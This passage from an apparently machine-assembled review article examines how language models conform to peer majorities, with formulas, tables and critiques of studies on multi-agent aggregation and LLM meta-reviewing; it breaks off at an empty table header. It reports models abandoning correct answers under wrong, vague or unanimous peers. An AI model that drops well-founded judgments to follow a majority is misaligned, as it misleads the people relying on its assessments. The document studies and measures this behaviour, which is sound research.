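The Doubt condition fits poorly with the idea of conformity as movement toward the majority. A model that abandons a correct answer there contradicts all six of the other agents, perhaps because it has learned to distrust them. This affects how to read the published "conformity rate," which averages 47.2% in the Doubt condition across Gemma2-27B, Llama3-70B, Qwen2-72B, GPT-4o and Llama3.1-405B, but only 23.5% when the group simply gives a wrong answer. A low independence rate may likewise come from either too much or too little trust in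 the other agents.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, track which wrong answer the model chose, unlike the harmful revision rate and the conformity rate. Their *conformity level* is the share of answers that match the one the whole group gave, and their *resistance level* is the share that match the answer the model gave alone. The remaining answers match neither. On factual questions, they test only items that the model first got right, so the harmful revision rate is one minus the resistance level, and the conformity level is the part of that rate where the model switched to the majority's answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave a significant number of answers that matched neither on an open-ended trivia test and on an object-counting task, and BenchForm's formula would have counted every wrong one as conformity.

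### Movements too small to change the verdict

A model may move a long way toward the majority without crossing over to it. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, detect this by reading the probability that the model assigns to each answer option. If m is the option the others support, the shift is

Δp = p₁(m) − p₀(m)

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities before and after the model sees the others' answers. If the probability of the majority's verdict rises from 10% to 45%, the final verdict is the same as before, and all the revision rates miss the change. The measure requires access to the model's probabilities, which is easiest with models whose weights are public.

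The influence that a 20-point shift represents depends on where the shift starts. A rise from 50% to 70% multiplies the odds by 2.33, which is what a 3–2 majority warrants when the reviewers are independent and each is right 70% of the time. A rise from 1% to 21% multiplies the odds by 26. To judge whether a shift is excessive, it is therefore better to compare the change in odds with the change that the evidence warrants.

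When the model gives a numerical score, the usual measure is the *weight of advice*, which *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) defines as

(x₁ − x₀) / (s − x₀)

Here x₀ is the first estimate, x₁ the revised one and s the advice. If a model first scores a paper 4, then sees an average review score of 7 and revises its score to 6, it has moved two thirds of the way to the advice, so its weight of advice is 2/3. The ratio becomes unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the model starts at 6.9 and ends at 7.2 with the same advice, its weight of advice is 3, although it moved by only 0.3 points.

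Regression can estimate how much each review contributes to the decision. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning*, the paper that introduced κ, model the probability of acceptance as

σ(ξ₁s₁ + ξ₂s₂ + … + ξₙsₙ)

where sᵢ is the score from reviewer i, ξᵢ is that reviewer's weight, and the function σ turns the sum into a probability. They used the weights to look for anchoring, which is extra weight on the review that the model reads first. For conformity the weights are much less informative. A model that averages the scores mechanically will weight all reviewers equally, but so may a model that checks every argument.

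The fitted formula also raises doubts. Chen and colleagues estimated its weights by least squares, even though the formula is logistic, and they used only 50 papers. Because the scores are all positive and the formula has no constant term, positive weights would give every paper a more than 50% chance of acceptance, including papers that all the reviewers wanted to reject.

Regression weights are more useful when there is a correct value to compare them with. In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, and told them how reliable each source was. When the evidence is measured in log-odds, a model that weighs it perfectly gives every source a weight of 1. A weight above 1 on the advisers means they moved the model more than their evidence warranted, which is conformity in the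 strict sense.

The nine models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Mistral Small 3.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B. In a legal scenario where every source was right 55% of the time, they gave the private clue a weight of 0.81 and the advisers a weight of about 1.55. The overweighting of advisers is modest, equivalent to treating a 55% reliable adviser as 58% reliable. Zhong and colleagues describe it as "normative-like", but a model with no social motive that slightly overestimated the advisers' reliability would have the same weights.

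### Why agreement coefficients are not enough

Statisticians have several standard coefficients for agreement, and it is tempting to apply one to the model and the majority. Cohen's kappa, the best known, is

(pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, illustrate it with two obstetricians who classified 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They agreed on 17 traces, or 85%. One called 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so if each had tossed a coin weighted to those rates, they would have agreed 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa is therefore 0.33/0.48, or 0.69.

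*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to more than two raters. It uses the same formula, but pₒ is the average agreement over all pairs of raters, and pₑ is the agreement expected if every rater answered at random, giving each verdict at the group's overall rate. *Krippendorff's alpha* is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For yes-or-no verdicts, the expected disagreement is also based on the group's overall rate, with a correction for small samples.

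The *intraclass correlation* applies to numerical scores and compares sources of variance:

variance between papers / (variance between papers + variance between raters + error variance)

The consistency version of the intraclass correlation leaves out the variance between raters. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both consistency and absolute agreement, because a higher value for consistency indicates a systematic difference between raters. If reviewers score three papers 3, 5 and 7 and a model scores them 5, 7 and 9, consistency is perfect but absolute agreement is only 0.67. The gap would show that the model is lenient, but not whether it followed the reviewers' ranking or arrived at it independently.

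The same limitation applies to all four coefficients. If half of the 100 invented papers deserve acceptance and errors are equally common in both halves, Model B and the majority each accept 50 papers. They agree on 68% of papers, compared with 50% expected by chance, so Cohen's kappa is 0.36, even though B never saw the reviews. They agree because both are fairly good at judging papers, and kappa corrects only for the agreement that coin tosses would produce. Kappa can also be misleadingly low. Vanbelle and colleagues warn that it can be close to zero despite 85% agreement when nearly all cases belong to one category, as they might at a conference that rejects most of its submissions.

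*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2020) introduced *error consistency*, a measure of agreement that removes the effect of accuracy. Two observers who answer independently and are each right 95% of the time will agree 90.5% of the time (*More Accurate, Less Human*, 2026). Error consistency corrects for this by applying Cohen's formula to whether each party was right or wrong. For accuracies a and b, the expected agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Model B's expected agreement with the majority is then 68%, which equals its observed agreement, so its error consistency is 0. Model A's error consistency is 1, and Model C's is 0.62, the highest value possible for two parties with accuracies of 80% and 90%.

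Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that if one party copies the other's result with some probability, otherwise answers independently, and has the same accuracy, then error consistency equals the probability of copying. But the proof assumes that copying is the only source of shared errors. For parties of equal accuracy, error consistency is also the correlation between their errors, and the nine models in Kohli's study had an average error correlation of 0.39 on one test without seeing each other's answers. Interpreting that correlation as a copying rate would wrongly suggest that the models had copied about 39% of the time.

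The remedy is to calculate the coefficient twice, once when the model reads only the papers and once when it also reads the reviews. Suppose its error consistency with the majority is 0.39 in the first case and 0.60 in the second. Difficult or misleading papers can account for the 0.39, because they affect both conditions, so the rise of 0.21 is the part to attribute to the reviews. Estimating this rise takes a lot of data. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, a 95% confidence interval for a single coefficient was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials.

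The two conditions should also differ in only one way. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compares the scores that a model gives to the same text with and without an earlier judge's score in the prompt. The prompt with the score also identifies the text as a revision and gives the attempt number. An intermediate condition that mentions the revision but gives no score helps, but the effect of the score still can't be separated from that of the attempt number.

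### Controls for a sound test

These before-and-after measures all need a baseline answer that the model gives without seeing the majority's view, and for meta-reviews it isn't obvious what that baseline should be. Without the reviews, the model needs the paper itself to have something to judge. If the experimenter then adds the full reviews, the model receives new arguments as well as votes, so a change of verdict may be entirely justified. Keeping the arguments in both conditions and hiding only the scores and recommendations in the first better isolates the majority's effect, although a review's tone will often reveal its recommendation.

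It also matters whether the model can later see the answer it gave alone. Qu and colleagues leave that answer in the conversation, while Zhu and colleagues ask the question again without it. Deutsch and Gerard's students conformed far less after writing down an answer, so a visible first answer might weaken the pull the experiment is meant to measure.

Models also change their answers when they see no one else's, so the test needs a control that only repeats the question. Hu and Qu asked six small models (Qwen2.5 in 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) to double-check their answers without showing them any others. The models abandoned 10.3% of their correct answers. Adding six lines of neutral reminders, such as a request to review the question carefully, raised this to 19.7%. For models like these, a harmful revision rate of 20% after six peer answers would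 not be evidence of conformity.

Another check removes the majority by having the other participants choose answers at random. When Zhu and colleagues did this, adding more participants made little difference to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A separate control removes the speaker but keeps the repeated answer, to test whether the model is responding to other people's agreement at all.

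The order of the assessments should vary too. If the three favourable reviews always come first, a model that gives too much weight to early text will appear to follow the majority. Ko and colleagues shuffled the peers' answers for this reason. Chen and colleagues kept the reviews in the order of the original list, so a large weight on the first review might reflect its position or something about the reviewers who tend to appear there. Showing the model the same reviews in several orders would distinguish between these explanations.

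Finally, the test needs enough cases in which the majority is wrong, and real reviews supply few. Even with the 20 in the invented example, the 95% confidence interval for Model C's rate of following wrong majorities would run from 27% to 73%. Most experimenters therefore invent peers who agree on a wrong answer. They should also invent peers who agree on the right answer, because otherwise a model that always disagrees with the majority would pass the test.

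Planted errors also have a drawback, because the model usually cannot know that its peers are so unreliable. Even a model that weighs the evidence perfectly will follow five good reviewers who agree on the rare paper where all five are wrong. To show that the model gave the majority too much weight, experimenters must either tell it how reliable its peers are, as Zhong and colleagues did, or give it evidence strong enough to outweigh them.

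## Do models that write meta-reviews side with most reviewers?

Some models side with the majority, though the evidence from older models is hard to interpret. Given the real reviews of ICLR papers, GPT-4o rejected more than half of the papers that the conference had accepted, which a model that copied the majority would be unlikely to do. In a more direct test from November 2026, eight recent models received three vague reviews that disagreed with one detailed review. GLM-5.3 moved far toward the vague majority, while Claude Opus 5 did not move toward it.

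### How people combine reviews

*A Sentiment Consolidation Framework for Meta-Review Generation* (Li, Lau and Hovy, 2024) argues that a meta-review has to resolve conflicts between reviewers and is "not a matter of majority voting". It suggests that human meta-reviewers work in three layers. They read the reviews and the discussion with the authors in the input layer. In the consolidation layer, they pick out individual judgements, sort them by topic (novelty, soundness, clarity, advancement, compliance or overall quality) and form one opinion on each. They then write up these opinions as a meta-review in the generation layer.

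Each judgement has a sentiment, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and a degree of convincingness, meaning how well the text justifies it. Convincingness should allow one well-argued objection to outweigh three weak endorsements, but it is hard to assess. When two PhD students annotated the same official reviews, their Cohen's kappa was 0.84 for sentiment and only 0.41 for convincingness. Agreement between the students and a 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 0.59 for sentiment and 0.01 for convincingness. The model could usually tell whether a comment was favourable, but its convincingness ratings matched the students' hardly better than chance.

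The three layers are a hypothesis about how chairs think, and Li, Lau and Hovy tested it mainly by building prompts on it. They have firmer evidence that chairs sometimes overrule the majority. In 23.7% of the PeerSum entries, the decision differed from the majority of ratings. In one case, the reviewers found little novelty in a paper. The chair agreed that the paper's modules weren't new individually but, like its authors, considered the combination novel. The 23.7% may overstate how often chairs overrule reviewers, because it counts a rating of 5 as favourable, and at ICLR a 5 has usually meant just below the acceptance threshold. Chakraborty and colleagues put the cut-off between 5 and 6 and found that the decision differed from the majority on 14.8% of papers.

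Reviewers can also influence each other before the chair decides. In *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (2023), Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues tested whether the first person to speak sways the outcome. They randomly assigned 1,544 borderline papers at ICML 2020, another large machine learning conference, to two groups. In one group they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and then asked the most negative one to contribute. In the other they reversed the order. Reviewers could ignore the requests and did not know about the experiment.

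The requests worked fairly well. According to the trial's 2020 preprint, the most positive reviewer opened 53% of the discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second, although the first group should have had more acceptances if the first speaker swayed the others. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The 95% confidence interval allows for a positive opening to raise the acceptance rate by at most one percentage point. Even if that whole increase came from the 44% of discussions where the request changed whether the most positive reviewer spoke first, the increase there would be only about two points.

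The trial varied who spoke first, not how many reviewers agreed, so it is better evidence about anchoring than about conformity to a majority. The reviewers' scores moved closer together. Those who opened the discussion shifted toward the average of the initial scores, whichever extreme they had started from, and the other reviewers offset that shift, so the average barely changed. This convergence may come from good arguments or from a wish to agree. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an earlier study of hospital care in which discussion increased agreement within pairs of reviewers but not between different pairs. If discussion had helped each pair find the right answer, the different pairs should have moved closer together too.

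*Social Influence among Experts*, a field experiment by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, comes closer to an aggregator's situation. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* (2019), 277 medical faculty members scored research proposals, saw invented scores from anonymous "other reviewers", and then decided whether to change their own. Stelmakh and colleagues describe the social influence as strong. So experts can respond quite strongly to other people's scores even if it doesn't matter much who speaks first.

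### GPT-4o as a strict chair

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) gave GPT-4o all the reviews of each paper in a random sample of 300 from ICLR 2025, along with the conference's rating scales, and asked for a meta-review with a decision. Seventy of the papers had been withdrawn, which left 230 with a real decision to compare with GPT-4o's.

| | Conference accepted | Conference rejected |
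|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o accepted | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o rejected | 63 | 123 |

GPT-4o's decisions matched the conference's on 167 papers, or 72.6%. In all 63 disagreements, GPT-4o rejected a paper that the conference had accepted. It accepted only 41% of the papers that the conference accepted.

GPT-4o could have copied the majority on every paper only if most reviewers opposed 63 of the 107 accepted papers and supported none of the 123 rejected ones. The majority would then have differed from the conference on 27% of the papers, always by opposing one that was accepted. That is nearly twice the rate Chakraborty and colleagues found, and real majorities make mistakes in both directions. If most reviewers favoured even one of the rejected papers, GPT-4o sided with the minority on it.

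A strict threshold explains the results better. Reviewers at ICLR 2025 could give scores of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, and accepted papers averaged about 6.5. A paper with scores of 6, 6, 6 and 8 is therefore a typical accepted paper, but a model that took the scale literally might read the three 6s as lukewarm. Sharma and colleagues similarly suggest that the scale labels an 8 only as "Accept", while people in the field know that it means a very good paper.

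Another possibility is that the model avoids taking sides. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of research automation, reports that models often write "diluted compromises" when reviewers fundamentally disagree. A model that wrote such a compromise would still have to accept or reject the paper, and it might treat rejection as safer.

Deciding between these explanations would require GPT-4o's acceptance rate for each split of the reviewers, broken down by average score. A model that copies the majority should accept a paper with four 6s as readily as one with four 8s, since both have unanimous support. A model with a strict threshold would accept only the paper with four 8s. A model that avoids taking sides would reject mainly papers with divided reviews. Papers where the chair overruled the majority would be especially informative.

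Sharma and colleagues also studied meta-reviews that people had written with a model's help. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text came from a model, and counted a meta-review as assisted if the share exceeded 15%. About 49% of the ICLR 2025 meta-reviews met this standard. Among papers with the same average score, spread of scores and research area, the odds of acceptance were 24% higher when the meta-review was assisted. That is about the effect of raising the average score by 0.06 points. (The published 95% interval for the underlying coefficient, 0.204 to 0.224, looks far too narrow, since the roughly 19,000 papers in the dataset could hardly determine it to better than ±0.06.)

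Chairs who used a model were thus slightly more lenient than other chairs, while GPT-4o on its own was much harsher, so they probably weren't just adopting its decisions. Chairs may use a model mostly for acceptances, which require less critical reasoning, or lenient chairs may be more likely to use one. The analysis doesn't include how the reviewers split, so it can't show whether using a model makes a chair more likely to follow the majority.

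### What happens when the reviews change

Changing one part of the input at a time gives better evidence about what influences the model. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with 508 papers that ICLR 2024 had accepted. GPT-4o received each paper with its reviews and rebuttal, before and after an edit to one of the three. One prompt asked only for an overall score, another also asked for a score on each aspect of quality, and a third followed ICLR's review template and asked for brief justifications. The table shows the average change in the overall score, which ranges from 1 to 10.

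| Edit | Overall score only | Score for each aspect | ICLR template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper: exaggerated contribution | +0.34 | +0.08 | +0.47 |
| Paper: technical details removed | +0.36 | +0.09 | +0.48 |
| Paper: typos and disorder | +0.32 | +0.06 | +0.47 |
| Reviews: hostile tone | +0.17 | +0.08 | +0.18 |
| Reviews: false criticisms | +0.27 | +0.06 | +0.42 |
| Reviews: verdict changed to "strong reject" | −1.65 | −0.01 | −0.58 |
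| Rebuttal: hostile tone | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.17 |
| Rebuttal: replies left out | +0.14 | +0.09 | +0.15 |
| Rebuttal: poor presentation | +0.09 | +0.08 | +0.16 |

Only the change of verdict lowered the score, and it also led to significantly more rejections with all three prompts. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that the model relies too much on the reviewers' overall ratings and neglects the content of the reviews. They found mostly similar results with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

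The other eight edits should have lowered the score or left it unchanged, but they all raised it. One suggested explanation is that GPT-4o, which also wrote the edits, prefers its own writing. But when GPT-4o reviewed the edited papers without any reviews or rebuttal, it scored them slightly lower than the originals. With the prompt that asked for a score on each aspect, the increases were nearly identical across edits, between 0.06 and 0.09. The increases seem to reflect a general difference between the original and edited runs, which a neutral rewrite could have measured.

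The verdict edit doesn't isolate the effect of a majority either. The paper's notation implies that every review was changed, although some passages describe a single reviewer. If all the reviewers of an accepted paper now recommend strong rejection, a lower score is reasonable even though their comments haven't changed. If only one reviewer's verdict changed, the result would show that a single harsh dissenter has a lot of influence, which is nearly the opposite of conformity. The effect also depended on the prompt, since the same edit lowered the score by 1.65 points with one prompt and hardly at all with another.

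### Recent models and a vague majority

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to isolating the majority's influence. It uses 118 ICLR submissions with clear outcomes, of which 58 were accepted with average scores of at least 6.5 and 60 were rejected with averages of at most 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote four new reviews of each paper, with assigned scores and verdicts. Three were generic and argued against the conference's real decision, while the fourth supported that decision with specific points from the paper. A model acting as area chair read the paper, the reviews and the authors' rebuttal and wrote a meta-review. The same model, acting as program chair, then read everything and made the final decision.

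The program chairs followed the generic majority in 48% of cases. As a baseline, Xie and colleagues measured how often the same models' decisions differed from the conference's when the models had read only the paper.

| Model | Decisions against the conference, paper only | The same with a generic 3–1 majority | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40% | 47% | +8 |
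| GPT-5.6 Luna | 36% | 50% | +14 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29% | 43% | +14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35% | 51% | +16 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21% | 38% | +17 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 42% | 66% | +24 |
| GLM-5.3 | 25% | 71% | +47 |

The differences, calculated from unrounded rates, average 17 points. Claude Opus 5 shows no difference, and the confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Terra includes zero, but the other six models clearly moved toward the majority.

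Opus did take the reviews into account. When three specific reviews supported the conference's decision and one generic review opposed it, Opus's decision matched the conference's 98% of the time, compared with 80% when it had only the paper. The majority swayed Opus only when its reviews were well argued, which is roughly how a good chair should weigh them.

Two further controls help explain the pull. Removing every numerical score reduced majority following by only three points, so the models must have been responding mainly to the text. When two specific reviews opposed two generic ones, the models moved toward the specific side by 17 points if that side agreed with the conference's decision and by 20 if it disagreed. The models therefore give some weight to detail, but in the 3–1 case the extra generic reviews usually outweighed it.

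Whether they outweighed it by too much depends on how informative a generic review is. From the paper alone, the models matched the conference 69% of the time, so if the conference was right, their own reading has odds of 2.2 to 1 of being correct. Suppose all four reviewers are independent and right 70% of the time. The 3–1 majority then has odds of 5.4 to 1, and the models should follow it every time. If the generic reviewers are instead right less than about 63% of the time, a model whose own reading agrees with the specific dissenter should keep that reading. It would then go against the conference only in the 31% of cases where it did so from the paper alone. The observed 48% lies between these two policies.

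A small pilot with human readers left unclear how much the generic reviews were worth. Two machine learning annotators checked the main points of the dissenter and one majority reviewer on four of the papers. Both found more of the dissenter's points accurate. One annotator accepted 13 of 16 from the dissenter and 10 from the majority reviewer, and the other accepted 11 and 5. But when they judged each side as a whole, one thought the majority was better grounded on all four papers and the other thought so on three. Xie and colleagues therefore say the pilot doesn't show that the dissenter was better supported. The experiment shows that most of the models are pulled toward the majority, but it doesn't yet show that the pull is excessive.

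They also tested 119 other submissions whose real reviewers had split 3–1. They kept the real scores but replaced the review texts, so that the majority made the specific arguments in one version and the minority made them in the other. The models' decision was the same for both versions in 691 of 711 pairs. The models may have been counting votes, or the submissions themselves may usually have supported the majority. The models matched the conference's decisions 76% to 78% of the time, and the majority of real reviewers did so 78% of the time, which fits either explanation.

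In the first experiment, telling the chairs to weigh evidence and not count votes reduced majority following from 48% to 28%, below the 34% expected from the paper alone with the same instructions. But some models became less willing to follow a well-argued majority. GPT-5.6 Sol's agreement with three specific reviews that supported the conference's decision fell from 99% to 84%. Adding a second decision-maker helped very little, since the program chair accepted the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases with the ordinary prompt.

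## How does the pull grow with the size of the majority?

Xie and colleagues' main experiment can't show how the pull changes as a majority grows, because its vague majority always had three members. In experiments on older models, most models kept their answers when one or two of five peers were wrong, but gave up many of them when a third was also wrong. One correct dissenter helped these models resist the majority much less than it helps people. Judge models from 2026 hardly react to a bare report of what most people prefer, although several recent models still follow a majority of full reviews.

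### From zero to five wrong peers

Ko and colleagues' experiment most closely resembles an aggregator's job. It gave the aggregator answers from five peers and varied the number of misleading peers from zero to five. The misleading peers all argued for the same wrong option, while the others tried to answer correctly. Each peer gave a one-sentence reason and ran on the same model as the aggregator.

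The questions came from three sets, BBQ, MMLU-Pro and MetaTool. BBQ tests social bias with short passages about people and three options per question. Some passages contain the answer, and others give too little information, so the correct option is "unknown". MMLU-Pro consists of exam questions, here with ten options each. MetaTool questions are about whether a request needs an external tool, or which of ten tools fits it. The table gives the accuracy of the six aggregators, in percent, on BBQ questions about gender whose passages contain the answer.

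| Wrong peers out of five | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma3 12B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.3 | 83.4 | 95.0 | 98.5 | 93.5 | 87.3 |
| 1 | 77.2 | 81.4 | 93.6 | 98.1 | 93.0 | 86.3 |
| 2 | 73.7 | 65.1 | 90.7 | 94.5 | 91.0 | 84.0 |
| 3 | 65.2 | 40.2 | 66.4 | 78.6 | 65.9 | 70.1 |
| 4 | 56.6 | 27.3 | 31.6 | 61.8 | 49.7 | 54.1 |
| 5 | 44.8 | 19.7 | 4.1 | 37.7 | 38.8 | 41.6 |

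The scores of Gemma3 12B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell by less than five points in total with the first two wrong peers, then by another 14 to 25 points with the third. Qwen2.5 14B's score dropped sharply with the second wrong peer, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell steadily from the first.

Gemma3 12B's accuracy fell the most. With five wrong peers, it was below 10% in all eight BBQ and MMLU-Pro categories, and below 1% in the four MMLU-Pro categories. Guessing among ten options would give 10%, so confusion alone can't explain scores this low.

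Good judgment would produce some of this decline. Suppose the aggregator treats each peer as independent and exactly as reliable as itself, so its own reading counts as one more vote. If its reading and all the honest peers are right, two wrong peers leave the right answer ahead by 4–2, three produce a 3–3 tie, and four put the wrong answer ahead by 4–2. The aggregator would then keep its accuracy with two wrong peers, choose at random with three, and nearly always be wrong with four. GPT-4o's accuracy starts to fall at the same point, but doesn't fall as far.

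Even so, the models probably gave their peers too much weight. The passage contained the answer, so checking it carefully would have been enough to reject a wrong answer, however many peers gave it. The peers were also copies of a single model, so their agreement was weaker evidence than their number suggests. However, the aggregator was not told that they were copies, and its prompt instructed it to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents", so it may partly have been following instructions. When Ko and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 14B to explain one of its wrong answers, its explanation cited "the majority of the responses".

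Ko and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, OpenAI's o4-mini, as the aggregator on BBQ, with GPT-4o as the peers. Its results can be compared with those of GPT-4o, which had faced the same kind of peers as an aggregator. On questions about race whose passages contain the answer, five wrong peers reduced o4-mini's accuracy from 99.5% to 71.7% and GPT-4o's from 99.2% to 51.6%. Reasoning hardly helped when the correct option was "unknown". Five wrong peers then reduced accuracy from 99.0% to 27.8% for o4-mini and from 99.0% to 23.7% for GPT-4o. With three wrong peers, o4-mini did worse than GPT-4o, at 66.8% compared with 88.2%. Reasoning seems to help mainly when the model can find the answer in the text.

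### Longer and better arguments

A wrong peer can influence an aggregator more when it gives a longer reason. In another experiment, Ko and colleagues used a single wrong peer and lengthened its reason from one sentence to three paragraphs. Qwen2.5 7B lost 3 to 4 points on BBQ. Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points on passages that contained the answer and almost none on ambiguous ones. Ko and colleagues suggest that a longer reason can lower scores as much as extra wrong peers do. That slightly overstates the effect for Qwen2.5 14B, which lost 16 points on the gender questions and 18 on the race questions when a second wrong peer with a one-sentence reason was added.

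Wrong peers also lowered accuracy more when they ran on a stronger model. With three wrong peers, Qwen2.5 14B answered 40.2% of the gender questions correctly when the peers ran on the same model, and 55.7% when they ran on the weaker Qwen2.5 7B. The difference was larger when the question was whether a request needs a tool, where its accuracy was 8.8% with the stronger peers and 39.0% with the weaker ones. Qwen2.5 14B was barely better than guessing on that yes-or-no question even without peers, at 56% accuracy.

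Ko and colleagues call this an effect of perceived expertise, but the prompt identified the peers only by number, so the aggregator could recognize a stronger peer only by what it wrote. The simplest explanation is therefore that stronger models write more convincing false arguments. Three wrong peers out of five could do moderate or severe damage, depending on the quality of their reasons, so the aggregators weren't just counting votes.

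### Is it easier to mislead a model than to correct it?

Qu and colleagues had models answer a question, then answer it again after six simulated peers gave answers without any reasons, such as "I go with (B)". The 2,500 questions covered logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. Six wrong peers raised the harmful revision rate from 15.6% to 62.9%, while six correct peers raised the beneficial revision rate only from 32.7% to 51.5%. These figures are averages across four models, which differed greatly.

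| Model | Harmful revision, mixed peers | Harmful revision, six wrong peers | Beneficial revision, mixed peers | Beneficial revision, six correct peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B adopted almost any unanimous answer, right or wrong. Gemma-2-9B usually kept its first answer, even when that answer was wrong and all six peers were right.

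Qu and colleagues offer two explanations for the asymmetry. One is that a bare answer may be enough to make a model doubt a correct solution, but not enough to help it solve a problem it got wrong. The other, mentioned earlier, is that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder.

A third possible explanation is that the harmful test moved the vote twice as far from the baseline as the test with correct peers did. In the baseline, the mixed condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one, so the right answer led each wrong answer by two votes. Six correct peers increased that lead to six, a change of four votes, while six wrong peers turned it into a deficit of six, a change of eight.

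This difference is large enough to explain the whole gap. In Qu and colleagues' regression, six wrong peers multiplied the odds of a harmful revision by 28.5, and six correct peers multiplied the odds of a beneficial one by 5.2. The first figure works out to a factor of 1.52 per vote over eight votes (1.52⁸ ≈ 28.5), and the second to 1.51 per vote over four. The match is partly luck, given how much the four models differ, but it means that the comparison with mixed peers is not good evidence that models are especially easily swayed by wrong answers.

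A follow-up analysis in the same study allows a fairer comparison because it includes only questions the models first got wrong. The models switched to the peers' answer 56.8% of the time when all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, and 52.7% of the time when all six agreed on the right one. The first figure slightly understates the pull, since some models must have already given the peers' wrong answer and so could not switch to it. The models were about as likely to follow unanimous peers whether the peers were right or wrong.

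In another experiment, Qu and colleagues gave between one and five of the six peers titles such as "team leader". The titled peers all supported one answer and the others opposed it, so each added title also moved one vote to their side. Going from one titled peer to five made the models about 30 points more likely to switch to the titled peers' answer when it was right, and 28 points when it was wrong. These figures combine the effects of titles and majority size, but they again show hardly any difference between right and wrong answers.

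### How much does each extra vote add?

If every vote carried the same weight, each one would change the odds by the same factor, as in the formula for a majority's lead. The probability would then follow an S-shaped curve, steep where the majority and the model's own reading are evenly matched and nearly flat at both ends. So a curve that levels off doesn't necessarily mean that later votes count for less.

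In Ko and colleagues' results for the gender questions in the first table, each additional wrong peer divided Qwen2.5 7B's odds of a right answer by between 1.2 and 1.6, so each vote had roughly the same weight. For GPT-4o, the first two wrong peers divided the odds by 1.1 and 1.3, the third by 5.2, and the last two by 2.0 and 1.6. The third vote, which created a wrong majority, counted for much more than the others. GPT-4o may have been responding to the majority as such, but the same pattern would appear if it gave every vote equal weight and its own reading was worth about one vote on most of the questions, because many of its answers would then change at the same point.

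Unanimous groups produce a similar rise. Zhu and colleagues showed Llama-3-8B-Instruct the same answer from one to nine peers, and the model followed them more often as the group grew, on both factual questions and matters of opinion. Asch's subjects, in contrast, conformed hardly more often when there were more than three opponents.

Qu and colleagues varied how many of a model's six peers gave an answer, while the rest said they were unsure. The models changed their own answers 25.3% of the time when no peers answered, 31.2% when two did, 31.5% with four and 34.9% with six. Qu and colleagues interpret this as an influence that grows more slowly with each added peer. But they split the peers who answered evenly between right and wrong answers, so the majority never grew. The models became less stable as more peers took a position, except for Llama-3.1-8B, which didn't follow that pattern.

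The other result comes from BenchForm's Doubt condition, where the majority is right in the final round after earlier mistakes. When Weng and colleagues reduced the majority from six peers to three, Llama3-70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6%. The effect of group size is large, but it doesn't show how a wrong majority gains influence as it grows. With a smaller majority, fewer peers had a record of mistakes, so the model had less reason to distrust the group.

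Zhu and colleagues found that models also conformed more to the majority on questions where their initial confidence was low. Llama-3-8B-Instruct conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity across the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam. A good aggregator would also defer more when its own judgment is less reliable.

### Does one dissenter help?

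One truthful partner reduced the errors of Asch's subjects to about a quarter. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) looked for the same effect in twelve models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B; Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B; and Qwen2.5 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B. Each model saw seven peers' bare answers to a question it had already answered correctly alone. The next table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer when zero to four of the seven peers gave the right one.

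| Correct peers out of seven | Models up to 4B | Models from 7B to 14B | Models from 27B to 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
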